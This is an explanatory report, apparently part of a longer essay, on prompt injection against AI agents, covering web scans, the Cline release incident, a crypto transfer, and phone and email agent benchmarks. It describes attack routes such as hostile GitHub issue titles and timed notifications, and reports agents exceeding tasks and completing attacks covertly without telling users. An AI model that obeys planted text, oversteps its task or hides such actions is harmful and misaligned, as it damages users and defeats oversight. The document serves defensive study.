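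This kind of monitor can catch a bad deletion whether an attacker, a lost instruction or a vague request led to it. But it has to work out what the user wanted, the same judgement the agent got wrong. It also relies partly on the agent's written reasoning. Jones and colleagues had no such reasoning from Operator, and they needed a stronger model to interpret its actions without it.

The cause also affects who is responsible for the damage. After an attack, a company can at least blame the attacker. When an agent oversteps by itself, responsibility lies somewhere between the user who gave the instruction and the companies that built the model and the software around it. According to Ahmed, Crawford told the Mobile World Congress that technology companies had too often escaped blame by saying the algorithm did it. She wants audits that trace an agent's work from start to finish and establish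 who was responsible for what went wrong.

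## Attacks found outside the laboratory

The attacks on Gemini and the browser assistants were demonstrations, and nobody attacked Yue's agent. To learn how often real users face such attacks, researchers have searched the web for planted instructions and found thousands. Investigators have reconstructed only a handful of incidents in which an agent seems to have obeyed one.

### How much planted text is on the web

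The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That portion contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), and the search returned 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked all the matches, grouping near-identical ones to save time. They found 12,075 real instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

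Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. The table groups the instructions by purpose, and its rows overlap because some instructions had more than one. The study doesn't separate actions from answers, so the last column is a rough interpretation of its categories.

| Purpose of the planted text | Instructions | Could it cause an action? |
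|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 | No, it spoils the answer |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | No |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Unclear |
| Make an AI system give itself away in its reply | 2,499 | No |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | No, it biases the answer |
| Lure an AI system into revealing itself, for example by contacting an outside address | 598 | Yes |
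| Change the model's behaviour or remove its limits | 295 | Not directly |
| Run a command, such as one that deletes a database | 157 | Yes, with the right tool |
| Reveal secrets or the system prompt | 13 | Only if the agent can send data out |

The three kinds of instructions that could plausibly cause an action make up at most 768 instructions, or 5% of the total, and appear on no more than 192 pages. Most of the 768 are traps that website owners set to catch bots, so text that could make an agent do something harmful is even rarer.

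More than half of the planted text is in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that the browser doesn't display. A browser assistant that works only from the page itself doesn't receive this text.

Website owners wrote about four-fifths of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, the route researchers used against Comet and Atlas. But Common Crawl holds little social media, where an attacker would be most likely to leave such a comment.

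Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive and reached a similar view. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the reader's files, which it thought unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

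Traps for AI agents are rare on the web, at one page in 124,000, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's scan and a report by the security firm Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. There are signs that criminals are now more interested. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

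### Why a count of pages is not a count of victims

Finding a page with instructions to make a payment doesn't show that any agent made one. The April study partly tested whether models follow the instructions it found. The researchers gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of these instructions, each in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, probably because plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the test measured the effect of the instructions on answers, not on actions.

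By a very rough calculation, an agent that opened pages at random and obeyed planted instructions at that average rate would follow one about once in eight million pages, and would then usually produce nonsense. But an attacker with a particular victim in mind can send the victim an email or a calendar invitation instead of waiting for a random visit.

The search was also better at finding crude attacks than sophisticated ones. It looked for known phrases, nearly all in English, which partly explains why 99% of the attacks it found try to replace the model's task outright. It would miss an instruction disguised as ordinary guidance, or one that a website shows only to AI visitors, so the researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

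### What would prove that an agent obeyed

Because a plain log doesn't show why an agent acted, an investigator who wanted to prove that planted text caused an action would need four things:

- the context at the moment the model chose the action, to confirm that the hostile text was in it
- the tool call itself, ideally with a value that the agent could only have got from that text, such as an unusual web address
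- a record from the receiving system that the call went through
- repeated runs with and without the text

The company that runs the assistant may hold the first two. Users generally don't, and may see only the result, such as a missing file or an unfamiliar browser tab.

### The Cline release

The best documented case involves Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort incoming *issues*, the bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent could run commands on its host machine. The software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so text written by strangers appeared among the developers' instructions.

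Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no reply. He made the flaw public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Someone else had probably used the flaw by then. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury searched public archives of GitHub activity with an AI tool. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), he reports that on 28 January an unknown account opened an issue whose title was meant to make the agent install a software package that the attacker controlled. The account closed and renamed the issue about five minutes later. Bargury found that the attacker had copied the technique from Khan, who had tested it on a public copy of Cline's code.

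The agent had no power to publish software, so the rest of the attack relied on conventional hacking.

1. The package ran the attacker's code on the machine where the agent worked.
2. That code flooded a shared cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deleted the legitimate files to make room, and the attacker put altered ones in their place.
3. Cline's nightly release job loaded the altered files, which stole the tokens needed to publish new versions.

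Cline tried to cancel its tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Yue's emails. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since one developer or automated system can download a package many times.

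The harm was small. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody took user data. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also considered the impact low, because the release didn't start OpenClaw's background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But whoever held the token could have published malware instead. Bargury thinks the person was a bug hunter proving a point.

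Cline has confirmed the flaw, the exposed token and the unauthorised release. The evidence that its agent obeyed the hostile issue title is only circumstantial. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the agent but doesn't publish a log of it happening. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker got in that way. He had noticed failed release jobs between 31 January and 3 February with the signature of a cache-tampering tool he had published. Bargury is highly confident that the agent obeyed the title, but the archives he used preserve the title and not what the agent did after reading it.

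A record of the agent's run on 28 January would probably show whether it obeyed. The title identified the attacker's package by a long string of random-looking characters, and a tool call containing that string could hardly be a coincidence. Khan got such a record from his own copy, where Claude installed his test package in every attempt, but he had to turn on more detailed logging first, so Cline may never have had one. Even without a record, the timing, the copied technique and the stolen token make it very likely that the agent obeyed.

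### A crypto transfer and a planted file

Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI testing, describes a second case, in which someone gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, a disguised message to translate. Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, treated Grok's translation as a valid command and transferred 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $174,000. The attacker sold them immediately. About 80% of the money was recovered after holders of the token identified the attacker.

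The attacker addressed Grok directly, so only Bankrbot's part resembles indirect injection. AMBCrypto, a trade publication, reports that the attacker had first used a digital collectible to unlock Bankrbot's ability to make transfers, which was as much a failure of permissions as of how Bankrbot handled what it read. AMBCrypto's account relies on "available breakdowns" of the event. The blockchain is public, so anyone can check that the tokens moved, but the transaction doesn't record why Bankrbot sent them.

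A more recent case involved a real attacker but apparently no damage. Coding agents are designed to follow instructions in a particular file, which they look for in a project's folder. In Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Forever Security reports finding such a file on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped it. Nobody knows how the file got there, and the only source is Forever, which sells protection against such attacks.

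When Forever tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The rate in the April study was 1.6%, though the two tests differ in almost every way. One likely reason for the higher rate is that Codex is supposed to follow such files in folders it trusts. Disguising the instructions as long, dull, ordinary engineering guidelines also helped, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. A search for typical injection phrases might well have missed the file.

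### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Published lists of incidents include demonstrations, so their totals are not counts of victims. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 "prominent studies and real-world incidents". It divides attacks into seven stages, from getting text into the model's context to achieving the attacker's goal, and counts those that went through at least four. The abstract gives 21 such attacks and the introduction gives 15, but both figures combine laboratory work with real-world abuse.

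One reading of this record is that the risk so far has been low. Attackers have had working techniques since at least 2023, but the known cases of harm are few and mostly mild. Large-scale theft would be hard to hide, because people notice missing money and strange messages sent in their name. Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google suggests that attackers saw injection as difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out their instructions reliably. Criminals also have older methods that work well.

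The other reading is that victims and vendors notice few of these actions and report even fewer. Some of the best evidence for this comes from incidents without an attacker. In October 2026, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, disclosed that AI developers' agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and accessed business records at Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of those organisations had noticed. The developers found out from their own reviews. An assistant misused inside its owner's account would be even harder to spot because it is supposed to be there.

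The confirmed cases also suggest that many attacks go unnoticed. The malicious package in the Codex case belonged to a campaign that ran for about two years before anyone caught it, according to Forever. Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked all its tokens, and learned only after the rogue release that it hadn't. Bargury could recover the deleted issue because independent archives copy public activity on GitHub, but there is no such archive for private inboxes.

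The two readings differ mainly over what share of cases comes to light. Three known cases imply about 30 in all if one in ten comes to light, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand does. The share must depend on the kind of harm. An emptied wallet gets noticed, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that agents have not been emptying wallets in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about leaks that are harder to notice, such as when an assistant opens a web address with a few meeting titles in it.

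The companies that run the assistants could better estimate how often these attacks work, because they can record both what a model read and which tools it called. Google's scan covered public web pages, not Gemini's records. A count of how often Gemini called an unrelated tool just after reading text that Google's filters flagged as hostile would be more useful than another search of Common Crawl.

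## Tests on phone agents: notifications, pop-ups and messages

Few real incidents are known, so most evidence on how often agents follow planted instructions comes from tests. Several of these tests use phone agents, which constantly see text that other people wrote.

### Between looking and tapping

Gemini reads notifications only when the user asks, but a screen-operating agent sees them without being asked because it captures the screen before each step. The capture may be a screenshot, a text description of the buttons and labels on the screen (the *accessibility tree*), or both. If a message arrives while the agent is booking a taxi, the next capture includes the notification banner and whatever the sender wrote.

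A notification banner covers about 13.4% of a phone's screen, compared with 1.2% of a laptop's, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The banner shows only about 40 characters of the message unless someone expands it, but that is enough for a short command.

The models also took time to decide, averaging between about 3 and 12 seconds in the same study, and the agents did not check the screen again before tapping. If a notification banner appears over the search bar during that time, a tap meant for the search bar can open the stranger's message. A filter for hostile text would not prevent this, because the model never saw the notification. Checking the screen again just before tapping might.

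The delay can also protect the agent, because a banner may disappear before the agent next looks at the screen. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that needs a tampered model, reports that banners usually last 2 to 5 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 9 seconds per decision in one set of measurements. If a 4-second banner appears at a random moment and the agent looks once every 9 seconds, the chance that it sees the banner is 4/9, or 44%. An attacker who doesn't know when the agent will look would often fail to reach it. Chen, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by timing their notifications to the agent's steps.

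### The first notification tests

A study published in February 2025 was an early test of attacks through notifications. The researchers sent text messages to an emulated Android phone while agents worked on 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark. In one version, the agent saw a hostile text meant to make it stop before finishing its task. In another, a notification banner appeared while the model was deciding what to do, so that its tap would miss the intended target. A third version combined the two.

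The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models. The percentages for the attacks are attack success rates.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed without an attack | Hostile text | Bad timing | Both | Tasks completed under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 54% | 59% | 26% | 55% | 29% |
| Screenshots and text description | 61% | 59% | 25% | 72% | 20% |
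| Text description only | 53% | 29% | 26% | 33% | 28% |

Attacks that relied on bad timing worked about equally well on all three agents, as one would expect, since they don't depend on what the model reads. Hostile text worked half as often on the agent that had no screenshots.

The study is best known for its highest attack success rate, 93%, against an agent running on GLM-4V-Plus. That agent completed only 13% of its tasks without an attack, so the rate had little room to fall, and it dropped to 11% under attack. In another set-up, the same model completed more tasks under attack (16%, up from 3%). Weak agents often keep repeating steps after finishing a task, and the hostile text got this one to stop.

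These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024. They are also weak evidence about unrequested actions, because an agent that stops early leaves a task undone but does nothing extra. Only the stray taps fit the definition, and most of them would at worst open a message.

### Pop-ups and text messages in GhostEI-Bench

Eight months later, *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of harms, including fraud and leaks of private data. Its 110 cases ran in 14 apps on emulated phones. In 75, a text message or pop-up interrupted the agent at a chosen moment, such as when it opened a particular app. Another 11 tested whether the agent mishandled sensitive information already on the phone, such as a password in a note. In the remaining 24, the user asked for something harmful.

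A language model judged each run from the agent's actions and the screenshots. The researchers then calculated a *vulnerability rate*, which leaves out runs where the agent failed through its own incompetence. GPT-5 fell for six attacks completely and six partly, and failed 37 cases by itself, so its rate was

(6 + 6) / (110 − 37) = 16.4%.

The other ten combinations of model and agent software had rates between 40% and 56%. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. But ability did not guarantee safety, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest failures of its own and 40% of the attacks on it still succeeded.

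More deliberation had mixed effects. When the agent software reviewed its own steps, GPT-4o's rate fell from 54.9% to 48.8%. Turning on explicit reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 60%.

The overall rates include the 24 cases in which the user asked for the harm, so they don't measure how often agents took unrequested actions. They also combine attacks of very different difficulty. A stranger can text anyone whose number they have, but an attacker can draw a window over another app only by having an app on the victim's phone with a permission that Android doesn't grant by default.

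### Messages, posts and files in MobileWorldSafety

The most thorough of these tests puts the hostile text inside the content that the agent's task requires it to read. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, published in August 2026, set 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, including ones for email, text messages, calendars, maps and shopping. The user's request was always harmless, and the attacker could not change the agent's instructions. The planted text came through one of five carriers:

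- messages addressed to the user, such as emails and texts
- web pages
- posts in shared spaces, such as the social network Mastodon
- stored records, such as PDFs, invoices and calendar entries
- answers from outside tools that the agent called

The researchers judged most runs by the phone's final state instead of the agent's account of its actions. For example, they checked whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. If it had, the attack counted as a success even if the agent also completed the user's task.

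In some runs, the agent completed neither the attacker's goal nor its assigned task. A language model classified these runs by whether the agent had taken a step towards the attacker's goal, had resisted but failed the task, or had never reached the planted text. A human expert checked 76 of the classifications and agreed with 70.

The attack success rate is the number of attacks carried out fully or partly, divided by the number of runs in which the agent reached the planted text. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 76 attacks and part of another 11, and failed to reach the text in 12 of its 142 runs. That gives

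(76 + 11) / (142 − 12) = 87 / 130 = 66.9%.

| Agent | Never reached the text | Attack carried out | Carried out partly | Attack success rate | Resisted and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 59 | 5 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 46 | 12 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
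| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two are specialised models that their developers trained to operate screens.

The partial cases depend on the language model's judgement, because the phone's final state did not confirm any harm. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's rate would be 58.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's would fall from 47.5% to 33.3%. The six agents' rates would then range from about 33% to 58%, which is still far too high for an agent that handles someone's email.

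Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance alone could move a rate by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The differences between Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are too small to rank them. Gemini 3 Pro's higher rate probably reflects a real difference.

Planted text in tool answers worked least often on every agent. Messages addressed to the user had high success rates on all four general models, perhaps because a message seems to call for a response. Web pages and stored records worked especially well on Gemini 3 Pro. Planted text may work less often in tool answers because they arrive separately in a structured format, while everything in a screenshot reaches the model as part of one image, so a stranger's email looks much like any other part of the app.

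The success of attacks also depended on the type of harm. Most agents were easy to lead into leaking information, writing false content, or deleting and disrupting things, all of which can resemble ordinary office work. Attacks that caused financial loss worked well only on Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers then added a safety prompt telling the model to treat content on the phone as untrusted. The attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Qwen3.5 mostly avoided attacks by getting stuck. It fell for 17 fewer attacks, but the number of runs in which it resisted the attack and failed the user's task rose from 2 to 20. It safely completed only two more tasks than before, while Gemini 3 Flash safely completed five more.

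A stronger defence for Qwen3.5 added a scanner for hostile text and a check before each action. It lowered the rate by only another 1.3 points, to 35.7%. Such scanners work well on obvious commands, but much of the planted text looked like normal app content.

### When an incapable agent looks safe

MAI-UI-8B has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it also failed to reach the planted text most often, in 53 of its 142 runs. If the researchers had counted those runs as attacks resisted, its rate would have been 36/142, or 25.4%, and it would have looked much safer than Gemini 3 Pro at 61.3%. Users would gain little from that safety, because the agent would also fail to answer emails it couldn't find.

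Leaving these runs out corrects most of the error, but the comparison is still not quite fair. The two rates come from different sets of tasks, and the 89 in which MAI-UI-8B reached the text were probably easier than the 130 in which Gemini 3 Pro did. A weak agent may also try to follow a planted instruction and fail. A better comparison would use only the tasks in which both agents reached the text.

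A less capable agent may reach hostile text less often but be more likely to obey it. Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the 142 tasks without an attack and 58 with one, but most of the runs in which it followed the attacker were on tasks it would have failed anyway. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that an agent struggling with a hard task follows the planted instruction because it offers a simple next step.

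*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence for both effects. The test has 83 cases in 12 apps. When a person with a security background chose in advance where to put the hostile content, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in 13.3% of cases. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model designed to run on a phone, missed it in 22.9%. The researchers' system, MobileProbe, chose the place after observing each agent's route, which reduced the misses to 4.8% for the Gemini agent and 6.0% for GUI-Owl.

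When the two models were exposed to hostile content nearly equally, content adapted from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% against GUI-Owl, the smaller model. An ordinary benchmark would have understated this difference, because it would have counted GUI-Owl as safe when it took a wrong turn and never reached the hostile content.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate rose when MobileProbe tailored the content to each case. The tailored attacks succeeded in 85.1% of cases against both models, and in 86.3% against a third agent that combined Gemini with a smaller model. Consistent with Ye and colleagues' explanation, a low score on an old benchmark may mean only that the model has learned to resist familiar attacks.

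MobileProbe had up to 15 attempts at each case, and averaged about eight against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 85% figure is not the chance that a single message works. In 39 of the cases, success meant only that the agent pressed "Accept" on a fake dialog in a tampered app, which the user would have had to install. In some of the others, it meant only that the agent failed the user's task. GUI-Owl failed 73.5% of its tasks with no attack, so some of the "successful attacks" on it were probably ordinary failures.

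More worryingly, agents often finished the user's task even after a successful attack, which made the attack harder to notice. Jin and colleagues looked at attacks that leaked data or made unauthorised changes, on tasks the agent could normally complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished the task after 68.1% of successful attacks, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl. Because Gemini was better at completing tasks, a user who checked only that the job was done would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

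Neither of these 2026 studies covers notifications. Jin and colleagues left them out because banners disappear quickly and hold little text, and Chen, Li and colleagues left them for future work. So the attack rates for notifications still come from tests of models released in 2025 or earlier.

### Pop-ups without an attacker

Gan and colleagues tested newer models with harmless interruptions. They gave 16 models 236 tasks on emulated phones and added anomalies that occur on real phones. One category covered unexpected windows, system alerts and sudden jumps to another app. None of these interruptions made a task impossible. The researchers counted a task as complete if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

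| | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% |

People closed the pop-up and carried on, while the scores of the three leading commercial models each fell by about ten percentage points. Allowing three attempts may hide part of the drop, since an agent that failed twice because of a pop-up could still pass on the third try.

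The test records whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they take unrequested actions. An agent counts as successful if it taps an advertisement before finishing the job, and as failed if it ignores the pop-up but then loses track of the task. The test therefore can't show how often agents press buttons in pop-ups unrelated to their task. It does show that an interruption can disrupt an agent's work even when nobody designed it to, so some of the damage in the attack tests may come from the interruption itself rather than the text's content.

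Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B on tasks with these interruptions, which raised the share of interrupted tasks it completed from 43.2% to 54.2%. The same kind of training without interruptions raised it only to 45.3%. An agent that has learned to get past windows quickly might also dismiss a warning that its user needed to see, but these tests did not measure that.

### What the rates mean for a real phone

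All of these studies used emulated phones, which let researchers reset the device and check exactly what changed. The apps were often real, but the researchers wrote the messages and set up the accounts. Chen, Li and colleagues simplified some of the harder tasks so that more agents would reach the planted text. For instance, they changed a task that involved a browser and an email app into a direct reply to an email.

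The attack success rates also come only from runs that contained an attack, whereas most messages on a real phone are harmless. A rate of 50% means that an agent followed half of the attacks it met, not that half of its tasks would go wrong. The risk to a user depends on this rate multiplied by how often the agent meets hostile text, and none of the studies measures that frequency. It is probably low for most people, but could be much higher for someone with a determined stalker or a valuable account.

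The main runs had no added safeguards. In MobileWorldSafety, the general agents could ask the user for missing information, but they did not have to ask before sending an email or deleting a file. Chen, Li and colleagues say that agents with mandatory confirmation or strict limits on their tools might behave differently. Google's assistant had several such protections by late 2025, so these rates reflect the models more than the products people use.

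The models tested are also older than those of late 2026. The newest model attacked was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no study included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose developers report fewer unauthorised actions. GPT-5's low rate in GhostEI-Bench suggests that newer models could do much better, although Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked safe until MobileProbe tailored the attack to it.

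## Tests on agents that use email, files and the web

Phone agents mostly work from what is on the screen, but many other agents read emails, files and web pages through tools. These agents are easier to test because researchers can write the tool results themselves and then check which calls the agent made. Such tests began earlier than tests on phone agents, and developers now report the results when they release a model.

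### A task, a planted instruction and two scores

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent what they spent in March. The agent calls a banking tool, reads the transactions and adds them up. One transaction record contains a planted instruction to change the user's password.

The run gets two scores, one for whether the agent answered the question and one for whether the password changed. Both are necessary because an agent that refused to read any transactions would be safe from this attack but couldn't answer the question. Researchers therefore often report *utility under attack*, which measures how much of the user's work the agent still completes when planted text is present.

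Two benchmarks from 2024 established this design. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, showed that planted text could lead agents with tools to take harmful actions or send out private data. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, pairs ordinary user tasks with *injection tasks*, the attacker's goals, in simulated accounts. The version Lee and colleagues used has 949 pairs, and office work makes up most of the overall score: 560 pairs are in an office workspace, 144 in a bank, 140 in travel booking and 105 in the messaging app Slack.

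Researchers can also score the same benchmark in different ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote their own attacks for AgentDojo. Competitors earned credit only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The paper's main results counted the attacker's task alone, which gives an equal or higher success rate for the same attacks.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how the attacker presents the instruction. Lee and colleagues ran several known attacks on four models from 2024 and 2025, without defences. Depending on the model, a bare instruction succeeded in 2.7% to 3.9% of the pairs, an InjecAgent-style attack in 3.0% to 9.1%, and AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack in 19.6% to 41.8%. A low AgentDojo score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

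At least one successor to these tests has become too easy for newer models. Anthropic used to report results on Agent Red Teaming, a private benchmark built from a public contest with 1.8 million submissions. According to TechFeed, Anthropic switched to a new benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. As with the older phone benchmarks, good results on the 2024 attacks may show only that a model has learned to resist familiar ones.

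### LivePI: real accounts and seven channels

AgentDojo's bank and inbox are simulated, while LivePI, published in May 2026, used real accounts that the researchers controlled. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, on a rented server and connected it to a live browser, a Gmail account, three chat apps and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance.

The planted instructions had one of five goals:

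- find wallet files and email their contents to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run the attacker's script
- send an outsider a summary of private emails
- transfer cryptocurrency to the attacker

They reached the agent through seven channels: an email, a text file on the server, a public code repository, a tutorial-style post on Gist (GitHub's service for sharing short text and code), and group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. For the email, the file and the Gist post, the researchers combined ten ways of presenting the instruction with the five goals, giving 50 cases for each channel. The group chats added 15 cases and the repositories four, for a total of 169.

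The researchers used GPT-5.3 to judge whether each attack had succeeded. If a successful attack would leave a trace, they also checked for it, for example in the sent mail or the wallet's transactions.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
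| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks succeeded every time, even when the sender was a stranger who couldn't message OpenClaw privately. They worked because OpenClaw's software wrongly passed on group members' messages under the "user" role, though it labelled tool results as tool results. Relabelling the messages might solve this.

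The repository cases are also unusual because the harmful behaviour was in code that the agent fetched and ran as part of its work. The agent could do damage without mistaking any text for an instruction, which makes these cases closer to ordinary malicious software. There were only four of them, so the percentages are also very rough.

In the remaining 150 cases, an attack could succeed only if a planted instruction in an email, file or web post influenced the model. The failure rates were 18.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 18.7% for GLM-5. Claude failed only one of these cases. Its other 17 failures came from group chats and repositories, so its overall rate of 10.7% mostly reflects the software around the model and the code it ran.

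The email, file and Gist cases used the same ten presentations and five goals, but GLM-5 carried out the attacker's goal in half of the file cases, 6% of the email cases and none of the Gist cases. A test that used only web pages would therefore have made GLM-5 look safe. It may have followed the instructions in the file more often because the file was a to-do list on the user's own machine.

The overall rates also depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. Weighting the five rows equally would raise Claude's rate from 10.7% to 30.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 27.2% to 50.8%. Neither weighting suits every user, since the first row is irrelevant to someone whose agent never joins a group chat.

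LivePI improves on earlier tests mainly by including the software that connects a model to real accounts. A simulation that delivered all planted text as tool results would have missed the group-chat flaw. It also couldn't have shown whether a harmful email was delivered, only that the agent tried to send it. But LivePI covers only one agent program. Zhao and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The judge also came from the same family as one of the models tested.

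### Starting an attack and finishing it

LivePI counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for browser agents by Evtimov and colleagues, separately scores whether the agent starts to follow the planted instruction and whether it completes the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues cite WASP as evidence that even leading web agents are vulnerable to simple attacks that people wrote with little effort.

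The gap between the stages can be large because an attack on a website may take many steps. Suppose planted text directs a browser agent to change the user's password. The agent has to leave its task, find the settings page, fill in the form and submit it. If it opens the settings page in 50 of 100 runs but submits the form in only 10 (invented numbers), the attack success rate is 50% by one measure and 10% by the other. In general,

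P(finish) = P(start) × P(finish, given a start),

which in this example is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The 10% is the better measure of the damage this agent would do today, while the 50% measures how often it treats a stranger's text as an instruction. An agent that is safe only because it can't navigate the settings page becomes more dangerous as it improves. If a later model starts the attacker's task just as often but finishes 80% of the tasks it starts, the attacker will succeed in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of runs.

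A false start can also do harm by itself. When Gemini opened the attacker's web address, that single step revealed the phone's rough location.

When an agent has a defence, tests can measure which harmful actions the model proposes as well as which ones take effect. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action takes effect outside the agent, but also records whether an undefended agent proposes it. A model that often proposes harmful actions may look safe when a good defence blocks them, and stop looking safe when a developer puts it in a product without one.

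### Whether the user finds out

If the agent mentions the unrequested action in its reply, the user has a chance to limit the damage. In the banking example, the agent might report the March total and add that it has changed the password, or it might report only the total. Most benchmarks score these two outcomes the same.

In August 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed splitting the attack success rate according to whether the final reply reveals the attack. They call an attack *covert* if it succeeds and the reply gives no sign of it, and *overt* if the reply discloses it, so that

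attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

The researchers tested the four models on all 949 AgentDojo pairs with no defences active. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. The table compares AgentDojo's strongest standard attack with one the researchers designed to go unmentioned in the reply.

| Model | Standard attack: succeeded | Of all runs, succeeded covertly | New attack: succeeded | Of all runs, succeeded covertly |
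|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

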